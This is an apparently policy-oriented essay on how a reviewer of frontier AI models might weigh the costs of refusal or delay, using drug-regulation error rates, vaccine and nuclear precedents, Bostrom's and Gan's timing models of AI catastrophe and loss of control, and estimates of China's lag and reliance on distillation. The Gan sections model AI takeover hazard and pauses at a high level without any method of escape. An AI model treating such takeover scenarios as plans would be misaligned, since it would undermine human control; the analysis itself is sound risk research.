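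Peltzman's study also measured a different benefit from the one an AI reviewer would look for. The 1962 amendments added a test of effectiveness to an existing test of safety, so the main gain Peltzman weighed against the lost drugs was the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. An AI reviewer would be trying to prevent attacks and accidents, and a rule that does more harm than good by keeping out useless products may still be worth having when the products it keeps out are dangerous.

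### Setting the error rate by disease

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat ask how strong the evidence for a drug should be, given the disease it treats. Trials typically compare a new drug with a placebo or the existing treatment. A useless drug can look effective by chance, so regulators customarily set a passing score that such a drug would reach only 2.5% of the time. A higher passing score would lead to fewer wrongful approvals of useless drugs but more wrongful refusals of drugs that work. The customary 2.5% rate is the same however deadly the disease.

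An earlier working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the calculation in detail. They first score the harm that each error does to a patient, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer its side effects, which they score at 0.07 based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. If the FDA rejects a drug that works, patients go on suffering from the disease, so they use the severity of the disease as the score. To calculate severity, they add the deaths the disease causes to the years people live with disability from it (weighted by how disabling it is), then divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, while prostate cancer, which has better treatments, scores 0.05.

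The trial itself also does harm. Some of its participants may be taking a useless drug with side effects, and a larger trial takes longer, so everyone with the disease has to wait for a drug that works. Finally, they assume that the drug has an even chance of working. Expected harm is then:

½ × N(c₁α + c₂β) + ½ × n(c₁ + γNc₂)

N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. The harm per patient is c₁ for a wrongful approval and c₂ for a wrongful refusal. α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. The last term is the harm from delay. In it, γ is the share of the disease's total burden added by the delay from enrolling one more patient in each half of the trial, and is set at 0.00004.

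They look for the trial size and passing score that make this sum as small as possible. For a trial of a given size, the best passing score is:

λ = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

Here d is the average score of a working drug, and a useless drug averages zero. If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the passing score is halfway between those averages. If wrongful refusal is worse, the passing score falls. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is about ten times c₁ and d is about 2.8 at the best trial size, so the passing score is roughly 1.4 − 0.8, or 0.6. A useless drug would reach that about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, c₂ is slightly smaller than c₁, and the passing score rises to about 2.25, compared with the customary 1.96.

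| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Chance a useless drug passes | Chance a working drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischemic stroke | 0.15 | 1,936 | 4.1% | 98.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

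These figures come from the working paper. In the published article, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. They calculate that the usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If we assume a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and the FDA would approve more than half of the useless drugs it saw. The calculation also counts the whole burden of the disease as harm from a wrongful refusal, although the working drug in the model has only a modest effect and would probably relieve only part of that burden. This makes the allowance for deadly diseases too generous. The underlying principle is more secure because it requires only that a wrongful refusal does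 more harm when the disease is worse and patients have no good alternative.

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, company executives and others could estimate how harmful each kind of error is, while FDA officials alone would decide on each drug. A similar division of work might suit a reviewer of AI models who can judge test results but has no special authority to weigh a lost cure against a cyberattack.

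The error rate is still central to American practice. The FDA has drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, in a trial's main analysis. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, the draft's first approach to designing such trials is to calibrate them to the false-positive rate.

### RotaShield and the difference between countries

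A disease can also be mild in one country and deadly in another. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using it, after reports that some vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a rare obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

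At that rate, vaccinating a million infants would cause about 100 obstructions. Rotavirus killed only perhaps 20 to 60 American children a year, out of roughly four million births, because hospitals could treat the dehydration. Without the vaccine, about 5 to 15 in a million American infants would therefore have died from the virus. Doctors can treat most obstructions too, so few infants would have died from either the vaccine or the virus. The vaccine would also have prevented many hospital stays, so the American decision was debatable but not obviously wrong.

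Rotavirus was then killing more than 400,000 children a year worldwide, nearly all in poorer countries. That is about one child in 300, or more than 3,000 deaths per million. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, and every obstruction it caused had been fatal, it would have saved about 15 children for each one it killed. The same safety finding could justify withdrawing the vaccine in the United States and continuing to use it in a country where the virus killed many children.

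Poorer countries never really got to make that choice, because their health ministries were reluctant to give children a vaccine that Americans had abandoned, and the manufacturer stopped supplying it. Two replacements reached the American market in 2006 and 2008, each after a trial of more than 60,000 infants. The harm from the withdrawal is limited to the children RotaShield would have reached in time. That excludes some of the rotavirus deaths in the years between, because many poor countries would have taken years to buy and distribute the vaccine.

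If an international body makes a single worldwide decision on an AI model, that decision could suit some members much better than others. A medical model, for example, may be worth more where doctors are scarce. Letting each country decide for itself works when the harms are local. The side effects of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, fell only on the infants who received it, so one country could accept the risk without imposing it on another. Separate decisions don't work for a model that helps criminals break into computer networks, because if one country approves it, criminals can use it to attack networks anywhere.

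### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Regulators can also cause losses by withdrawing something people already use. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Japan's reactors stopped operating and utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the price rise as a natural experiment because the accident caused it, not a change in people's health. They estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and how much this increased deaths in very cold weather, when people need heating. They concluded that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself. A later version appeared in the Journal of Health Economics as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*.

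The study depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. For example, people might have used less electricity because the government asked them to, and stress or disruption might have caused some of the additional deaths. The estimate also covers only the harm from higher electricity prices and leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution, so in that respect the shutdown may have been more harmful than the study suggests.

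Comparing deaths from the shutdown with deaths from the accident is of limited use in judging whether the shutdown was worthwhile, because the shutdown could not prevent deaths from an accident that had already happened. An analyst would instead compare the deaths from higher prices with the deaths from future accidents that the shutdown prevented. That requires an estimate of the chance of another meltdown, which records of winter deaths cannot provide. Some of the deaths from higher prices could also have been avoided with the reactors closed, because the government could have helped elderly people pay for heating.

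The study shows how a safety decision can kill people who have no obvious connection with the product. No record would have listed an old man who died in a cold flat as a victim of nuclear policy. Researchers could estimate such deaths only afterwards, from data on prices, temperatures and mortality, whereas someone reviewing an AI model would have to predict losses like these before they happened.

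### How far the drug evidence applies to frontier AI

Part of the reasoning about drugs applies to AI with little change. A reviewer should be more willing to risk a wrongful approval when a wrongful refusal would do more harm. The reviewer should also count only what the new model adds to existing ones, just as severity scores for diseases reflect the treatments patients already have. If hospitals can do nearly as well with last year's model, refusing the new one does patients little harm. Economists have tried to model the harm from delaying advanced AI in general, which may be much larger than the harm from delaying any one release.

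The benefits of a frontier model are harder to measure than those of a drug. A drug company tests its product for a stated disease, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of them discovered only after release. Researchers can run a trial of a model that helps doctors read scans, and a reviewer could give the result real weight. But that trial would not measure the value of the model's other uses, or the chance that someone will use it to make a weapon.

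The harm from a drug also has a limit, because a bad drug injures mainly the people who take it. Montazerhodjat and Lo could therefore use a modest figure for side effects. The same formula gives very different results if a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose a wrongful approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (an invented ratio), and the reviewer's evidence is no better than the pancreatic cancer trial would provide. The passing score rises from 0.6 to nearly 3.9. A harmful model would then pass less than once in 10,000 times, but a beneficial one would fail about 85% of the time. The method that supports lenient approval of drugs for deadly diseases can therefore justify very strict approval of AI models, depending on a ratio that nobody has the data to determine.

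Drug regulators also know who could benefit from a drug. Patients with a particular cancer can say what risks they would accept, and those who take the drug can give informed consent. A reviewer who refuses an AI model usually can't identify the people it would have helped, and the people most at risk from approval may never use it. Surveying patients who might benefit from the model would therefore cover only some of the people whose views matter. Those patients' wishes should still count, but they can't consent for everyone else.

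Regulators can also correct some wrongful approvals by withdrawing the drug, as happened with RotaShield, although this does not help people it has already injured. Similarly, a developer can shut off access to a model that runs only on its own servers, but not once the weights have been published or stolen. Where the law lets reviewers weigh benefits, they could accept weaker evidence for limited access to a hosted model than for publishing its weights. Patients could benefit earlier, and reviewers would learn more about the model while the developer could still shut it off.

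## What a delay of advanced AI costs and what it buys

An analyst can value a delay of advanced AI by comparing the benefits people lose with the safety researchers gain in the meantime. Careful comparisons have reached opposite answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published one calculation in which humanity should accept a large risk of extinction to get advanced AI soon, and another in which it should wait millions of years to lower that risk by a single percentage point.

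Much of this work concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A reviewer usually has a much smaller decision to make, whether to approve a single model, so the results need adjusting before they apply.

### The gamble for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He counts only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

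(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The acceptable risk in the model is so high because everyone in it will die fairly soon anyway. Extinction would take 40 years of life from the average person, while success would give them 35 times as many. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%, which is still far above anything a nuclear or aviation regulator would allow.

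Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch would be worthwhile under the model even if it killed 96 people in every 100 and gave the other four 1,400 years each, because total life-years would rise. Few people would accept that. Bostrom offers the simple model only as a starting point, and says that even his fuller analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

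### How long to wait for safer AI

His next model allows a launch at any date and assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting has a price, because about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year before the launch. The best waiting time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research lowers that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). Under the formula, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is 18.6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% is about eight months.

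Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for the same starting risk and rate of progress.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 18.6% |
| Each later year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 15.1% |
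| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 20% |
| Extra life is worth less to people who already have a lot of it | 1.1 years | 17.9% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the gain is life in the distant future, which then counts for little, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, since people lose more by postponing it. Diminishing returns make the gamble less attractive, because if the 900th extra year is worth less than the tenth, someone with 40 years left has more to lose from an early death than the simple average implies.

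The speed of safety research can matter more than any of these. Under the first set of assumptions and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait in the model is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the risk a year. If research removes 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes just 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because waiting achieves so little.

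Bostrom also expects research to go fastest once there is a finished system to study. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows. With a 20% starting risk, a pause at that stage is best in seven of his eight scenarios, lasting between 3.6 months and 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are guesses, so the pause lengths calculated from them are too.

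He finds that safety tests improve the outcome when the launch date can depend on their results. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. These results favour a reviewer who decides on evidence over a moratorium with a fixed end date.

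### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had reached a very different conclusion, that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. He accepted that every year of delay wastes potential lives, because an advanced civilisation could spread through the reachable universe and support an enormous number of happy people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up at most about 1% of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

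The 2026 model's figures imply that, when the risk is small, reducing it by one percentage point justifies a much shorter delay, of about five months. The main difference is whose welfare counts. The earlier paper included everyone who might ever live, for whom a short delay is trivial, whereas the 2026 model includes only people alive now, about one in forty of whom die each year.

Bostrom has not necessarily changed his mind. He had already made the point that concern for present people favours speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. In a note to the online version of the 2026 paper, he says that he had planned to analyse the question from the wider perspective too, and that choosing the best date overall would require considering factors he left out.

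Critics doubt that readers will remember the restriction. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and considers the paper accelerationist. He was 58 when he wrote this, although Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people, because they have less time to wait.

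Bostrom's reasoning also implies that existing people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble of developing advanced AI sooner. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should favor faster development. But people also care about their grandchildren, and an older person may prefer to wait for their sake.

An approval body can't avoid this choice by combining the two views, because the possible future population is so large that even a small weight on distant generations decides the result. Most public decisions give people in future millennia little or no weight, so an international body that used the 2003 calculation would be applying an unusual standard. A body that ignored future generations entirely would count human extinction as only eight billion early deaths. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk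 of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk, which is worrying if the people who decide are thinking mainly of themselves.

### What extra wealth is worth

Advanced AI could bring benefits besides longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. People initially value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption.

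Society should keep running the AI as long as another 10% of consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything, which is true until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. This ratio rises from six towards ten as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

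| γ | Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, the ratio rises by one each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold. It has to rise from six to ten, which takes 40 years at 10% growth, and a 1% annual risk over 40 years adds up to a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, people reach the limit after consumption has grown by just over half, and the total risk is 4%. People who agree on every fact about the AI can therefore disagree about which of these risks to accept, because they disagree about how much a rich person gains from being richer. The answer also depends on the annual risk. If it were 2%,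 society should stop when the ratio reached five, and because the ratio is already six, society should not start.

Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most about 14%, since the benefit a person can get from consumption is limited. But the smaller gain Bostrom considers, 20 extra years of life, justifies a risk of 33% with no gain in wealth, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Summarising Jones, Bostrom notes that the total risk Jones's planner would tolerate is much higher if AI reduces mortality.

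A net test that counts only averted harm as a forgone benefit leaves out higher incomes, which are the weaker part of the case for taking risks. It keeps the medical benefits, which are the stronger part but depend on the AI actually producing cures. Jones's simple example also leaves out temporary delay. The annual risk stays at 1% however long society waits, so society can only run the AI or stop.

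### When a month of delay lowers the risk

Bostrom treats a launch as a single event and assumes the AI poses no danger beforehand. In practice, developers keep running their existing systems while they wait, and they build stronger ones in steps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this process, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, the process takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

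Both numbers are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the second is high compared with other estimates. Gan cites another group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet:

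hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard, h, is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the system runs. Step hazard, k, is the danger of moving to a more capable system, and it depends on how far developers advance, regardless of how long they take. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both. If developers take the same steps more slowly and S doesn't grow, the total step hazard stays the same and the state hazard rises, because each system runs longer. Slowing down therefore lowers total risk only if researchers learn enough about safety in the meantime.

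The value of a month's pause is:

v = m × A − w

At the start of the period, the total hazard still to come, A, is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month, so the safety knowledge gained in a month, m, is 0.086. The first system is fairly safe, so the hazard of running it for a month, w, is only 0.002. A month's pause then gives a net reduction in total hazard of 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

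The benefit of a pause shrinks as development proceeds. After month 15.9 of the 18, pausing raises the total risk, because the current system is by then dangerous to run and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7 if the developer moves its research computers to safety work during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if all the computers serve customers.

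If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and slowing down only prolongs the danger. Gan calculates that in that case, limiting the computing power for research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The result depends mostly on m, which nobody has measured. Gan chose its value so that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a target taken from the AI Futures Project's estimate for a system of outside safety assessors. The model therefore assumes the benefit of an early pause and provides no evidence that safety research works. It also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the danger continued, knowledge gained late in development would protect people for years afterwards, and late pauses would look better. Continuing danger is the more realistic assumption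 for an ordinary approval, since a released AI model can do harm for as long as people use it.

The conclusion about timing is more robust. Halving every hazard in the model halves both A and w, so a month's pause is worth half as much but stops being useful on the same date. People who disagree about whether the danger is 75% or 10% can still agree on when a pause would help, provided they agree on how productive the research is.

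Gan's results lend some support to Bostrom's advice to pause late, but only under particular conditions. The best time to begin a year's pause is month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive during the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the systems at the end. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. Pausing immediately is still best if only the productivity of research changes, and waiting two months gains almost nothing if the only change is that early research becomes less applicable.

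Gan's and Bostrom's models are less opposed than they appear. Gan's rate of safety progress comes to about 64% a year. Putting that rate and a 75% starting risk into Bostrom's first timing formula, which counts only people alive today, gives a wait of about 3.4 years. So even a government that cared only about its present citizens could have reason to wait for years, if it believed the danger was high and research would reduce it quickly.

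Gan also estimates what customers lose when computing power goes to safety work and better systems arrive later. One plan devotes 7.5 months entirely to safety research and then resumes development at its original pace. Customers lose about half the value of their AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five. The plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan reports both the losses and the risk but does not convert one into the other, so someone else has to decide whether the lower risk justifies the losses.

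### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause may also make later progress faster. While developers hold back from training stronger models, manufacturers keep producing chips and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these at once. Bostrom lists this buildup, called a compute overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire, since AI might then advance explosively in a world that had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

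In Gan's model, available computing power doubles every six months. After a year's pause, a developer has four times as much, which doubles the speed of its research. A 12-month pause at the start therefore postpones the end of the process by only about five months. Counting a year's pause as a year's extra time before the most dangerous systems arrive overestimates the delay.

A pause can reduce danger even if progress is faster afterwards. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if researchers learned nothing from it, because developers would then spend less time running each of the dangerous systems. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after month 12.8. This finding depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. If rushed steps are more dangerous, perhaps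 because testers can't keep up, the overhang could cancel or reverse the benefit.

A regulator could limit the problem by controlling how development resumes. In Gan's model, a developer needs half of its computing power to follow the original schedule before a year's pause, but only an eighth afterward. The developer could put the rest into safety work or customer services. A cap on computing power for research would hold development to that pace, although somebody would have to verify compliance.

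The overhang is mainly a problem for broad pauses. If a reviewer refuses one model, its developer can keep using the same computers to serve customers or train a different model, and other developers carry on as before. The overhang would be larger if an international body stopped all frontier training for a year. Investors might buy fewer chips if they expected the pause to last, which would reduce the overhang, but Gan assumes computing power grows at the same rate regardless.

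### Benefits that approved models cannot supply

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom uses to show that a world without superintelligence isn't safe. That is about five million deaths a month, but refusing a model would lead to that many deaths only if the model would have ended all death a month sooner and nothing else could have. As with drugs, the reviewer should count only the benefits the new model adds to those of models already approved.

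Suppose a new model would help doctors and researchers prevent 10,000 deaths in a year, and models already on the market could help them prevent 9,000 of those. Refusing approval for a year would then result in 1,000 more deaths. The number would be lower if something other than AI were limiting medical progress. Bostrom himself doubts that near-superintelligent systems would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to spread. If trial centres are fully booked, finding a promising drug a month later may not delay its reaching patients.

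Medical progress made with approved models also strengthens the case for waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If medicine had already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, it would be 6.3 years, because few people would die during the pause.

The symmetry rule from risk tradeoff analysis applies to this subtraction. A reviewer who leaves out benefits that approved models can supply must also leave out misuse that those models already make possible. When a reviewer refuses one model after another, each refusal may seem to sacrifice little because the last approved model does nearly as well, while patients fall further behind what they could have had. Someone therefore needs to estimate the total loss from a series of refusals, just as someone needs to monitor the total risk from a series of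 small approvals.

### Delays that can end and catastrophes that cannot

A delay is more valuable when it is likely to produce information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, and six months of testing would settle whether it would. Approving the model now means accepting the whole 10% risk. Waiting means losing six months of benefits, but the reviewer can then approve the model if it is safe and refuse it if it isn't. Waiting is better unless those benefits are worth more than a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe. If the tests would reveal nothing and the developer would not make the model any safer in the meantime, waiting loses the benefits without reducing the risk.

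The argument also requires that the delay can end. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Each time the launch date arrived, officials could find it reasonable to wait a little longer, and whoever was in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. If such a body wants to treat its refusals as reversible, it needs to set a date for reconsidering each one and say what evidence would change the decision.

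## Whether a rival would build it anyway

When a reviewer postpones a model, its developer has to wait but a foreign competitor doesn't. People who want the model approved often say that a rival would build it anyway. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A rival will build a comparable system whatever the reviewer decides.
2. If the reviewer refuses, the rival's system will arrive earlier, be more likely to arrive, or be more dangerous when it does.
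3. That increase in danger is greater than the danger the reviewer avoids by refusing.
4. Therefore the reviewer should approve.

People often argue only that a rival would build the model anyway. That proves little by itself, because if the rival's system would be equally dangerous whether or not this one was approved, refusing approval would not increase the risk from rivals. Criminals could use the rival's model instead of the refused one, but only once it existed, and software companies could use the time before then to fix flaws in their products.

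Accidents also don't shift from one model to another as misuse does. If two developers each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. Approving one system because the other exists therefore adds to the total risk.

### Counting only the change in rival danger

Suppose a reviewer's advisers estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by rivals at 0.5% if the reviewer approves a model and 0.9% if the reviewer refuses (these numbers are invented). Refusal then adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. A common mistake is to attribute the whole 0.9% to refusal, although rivals would pose a 0.5% risk even if the reviewer approved the model.

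If refusal also leaves rivals without a model to copy, the danger after refusal might be 0.6 instead of 0.9, so refusal would add 0.1 points of risk. The table applies each way of counting to two models, one that would itself add 0.7 points of risk and a safer one that would add 0.2.

| How the advisers count | Rival danger after approval | Rival danger after refusal | Cost of refusal | Model adding 0.7 | Model adding 0.2 |
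|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rival danger, by mistake | Ignored | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Passes |
| Only the change | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Fails | Passes |
| Only the change, with less to copy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails |

To estimate the change, the advisers need to know how close the rival is and how much it depends on the country whose model is under review. Researchers have tried to estimate both for China and the United States.

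### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison includes models up to December 2025.

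Later estimates disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing or widening. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that leading Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) matched American ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could now widen to nine months, because the US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Both reports could be right, since the institute tested models that predate the new restrictions.

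These figures depend on when a model counts as finished. Epoch uses the date of public release, but American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. New models also arrive in jumps, so an analyst has to either match a Chinese model with an American one slightly above or below it or draw a smooth line through the scores. scaling01 prefers the smooth line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

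Differences in test scores are even less helpful to a reviewer. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Nobody can convert that gap into a lead in months without knowing how hard the last few points are to gain.

None of these estimates measures how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped. A seven-month gap means that Chinese developers are now where American developers were seven months ago. Chinese developers had American models to learn from during that time, and would have fewer new ones if the United States stopped, so catching up could take longer than seven months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the present lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The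 post gives no calculation for the one-year figure and describes its proposals as the product of about a week's work.

### How far they depend on American models

Chinese developers learn from American models partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Many companies use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models (the think tank CNAS, 2026), but American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

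The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese developers. As ChinaTalk describes the method, the institute starts with computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the institute calculates that this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then estimates from experiments that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measured.

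The fit is encouraging, but there have been few experiments. In one, distilling DeepSeek's most powerful model into a small one, using 800,000 examples, raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But both models belonged to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the small one was far less capable than frontier models, which copying may help less.

According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the institute's figure is a little low because distillation is only one way to follow a leader. A developer can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, hear about a promising method from another developer's researchers, or steal a model. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, instead of six or seven. Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, likewise told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without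 distillation. Khan has written on AI policy for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate may not be independent of the institute's.

| Source | What the figure measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average lag of Chinese models since 2023, by public release | 7 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Lag of leading Chinese open-weight models | 4–7 |
| Tom's Hardware | Possible lag after new limits on chips and copying | Up to 9 |
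| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | Lag expected from computing power, without distillation | About 13 |
| ChinaTalk | Lag without any help from following the US | 13–14 |
| AI Futures Project | Time to catch up if the US halted | About 12 |

Other writers doubt that copying explains so much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that the benefits of distillation vary greatly from one skill to another, and that most distillation is routine processing of data the developer already has. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and Chinese developers have found several of the methods that make models cheaper to run. If they need American models less than the Institute for Progress believes, withholding one deprives them of less.

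Copying may also have a limit. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news report that he thought copying could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. If the leading models stopped improving, a rival that relied on copying would slow down as it caught up, at least until it learned to work without a leader.

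American developers are also trying to stop the copying themselves. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, rivals will be able to copy little from an approved model, so refusing approval to prevent copying will achieve little. A reviewer should therefore use current evidence on copying and not assume that it will keep helping Chinese developers as it did in 2025.

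### Refusing release and stopping training

If a reviewer refuses only the release of a model, its developer can still use it internally, but rivals cannot learn from its answers. In a simple example from ChinaTalk, following American models puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If American developers all held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might barely change. The newsletter predicts that such delays would preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. An index based on release dates could still show China catching up, because it would not include the best American models.

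That example applies only if every leading American developer waits. If a reviewer refuses only one model, Chinese developers can copy the other American models, and the other American developers can keep extending the lead. A single refusal therefore does less to slow Chinese developers, or to help them overtake, than the two sides of the debate tend to claim. It could matter much more if the refused model were far ahead of all others.

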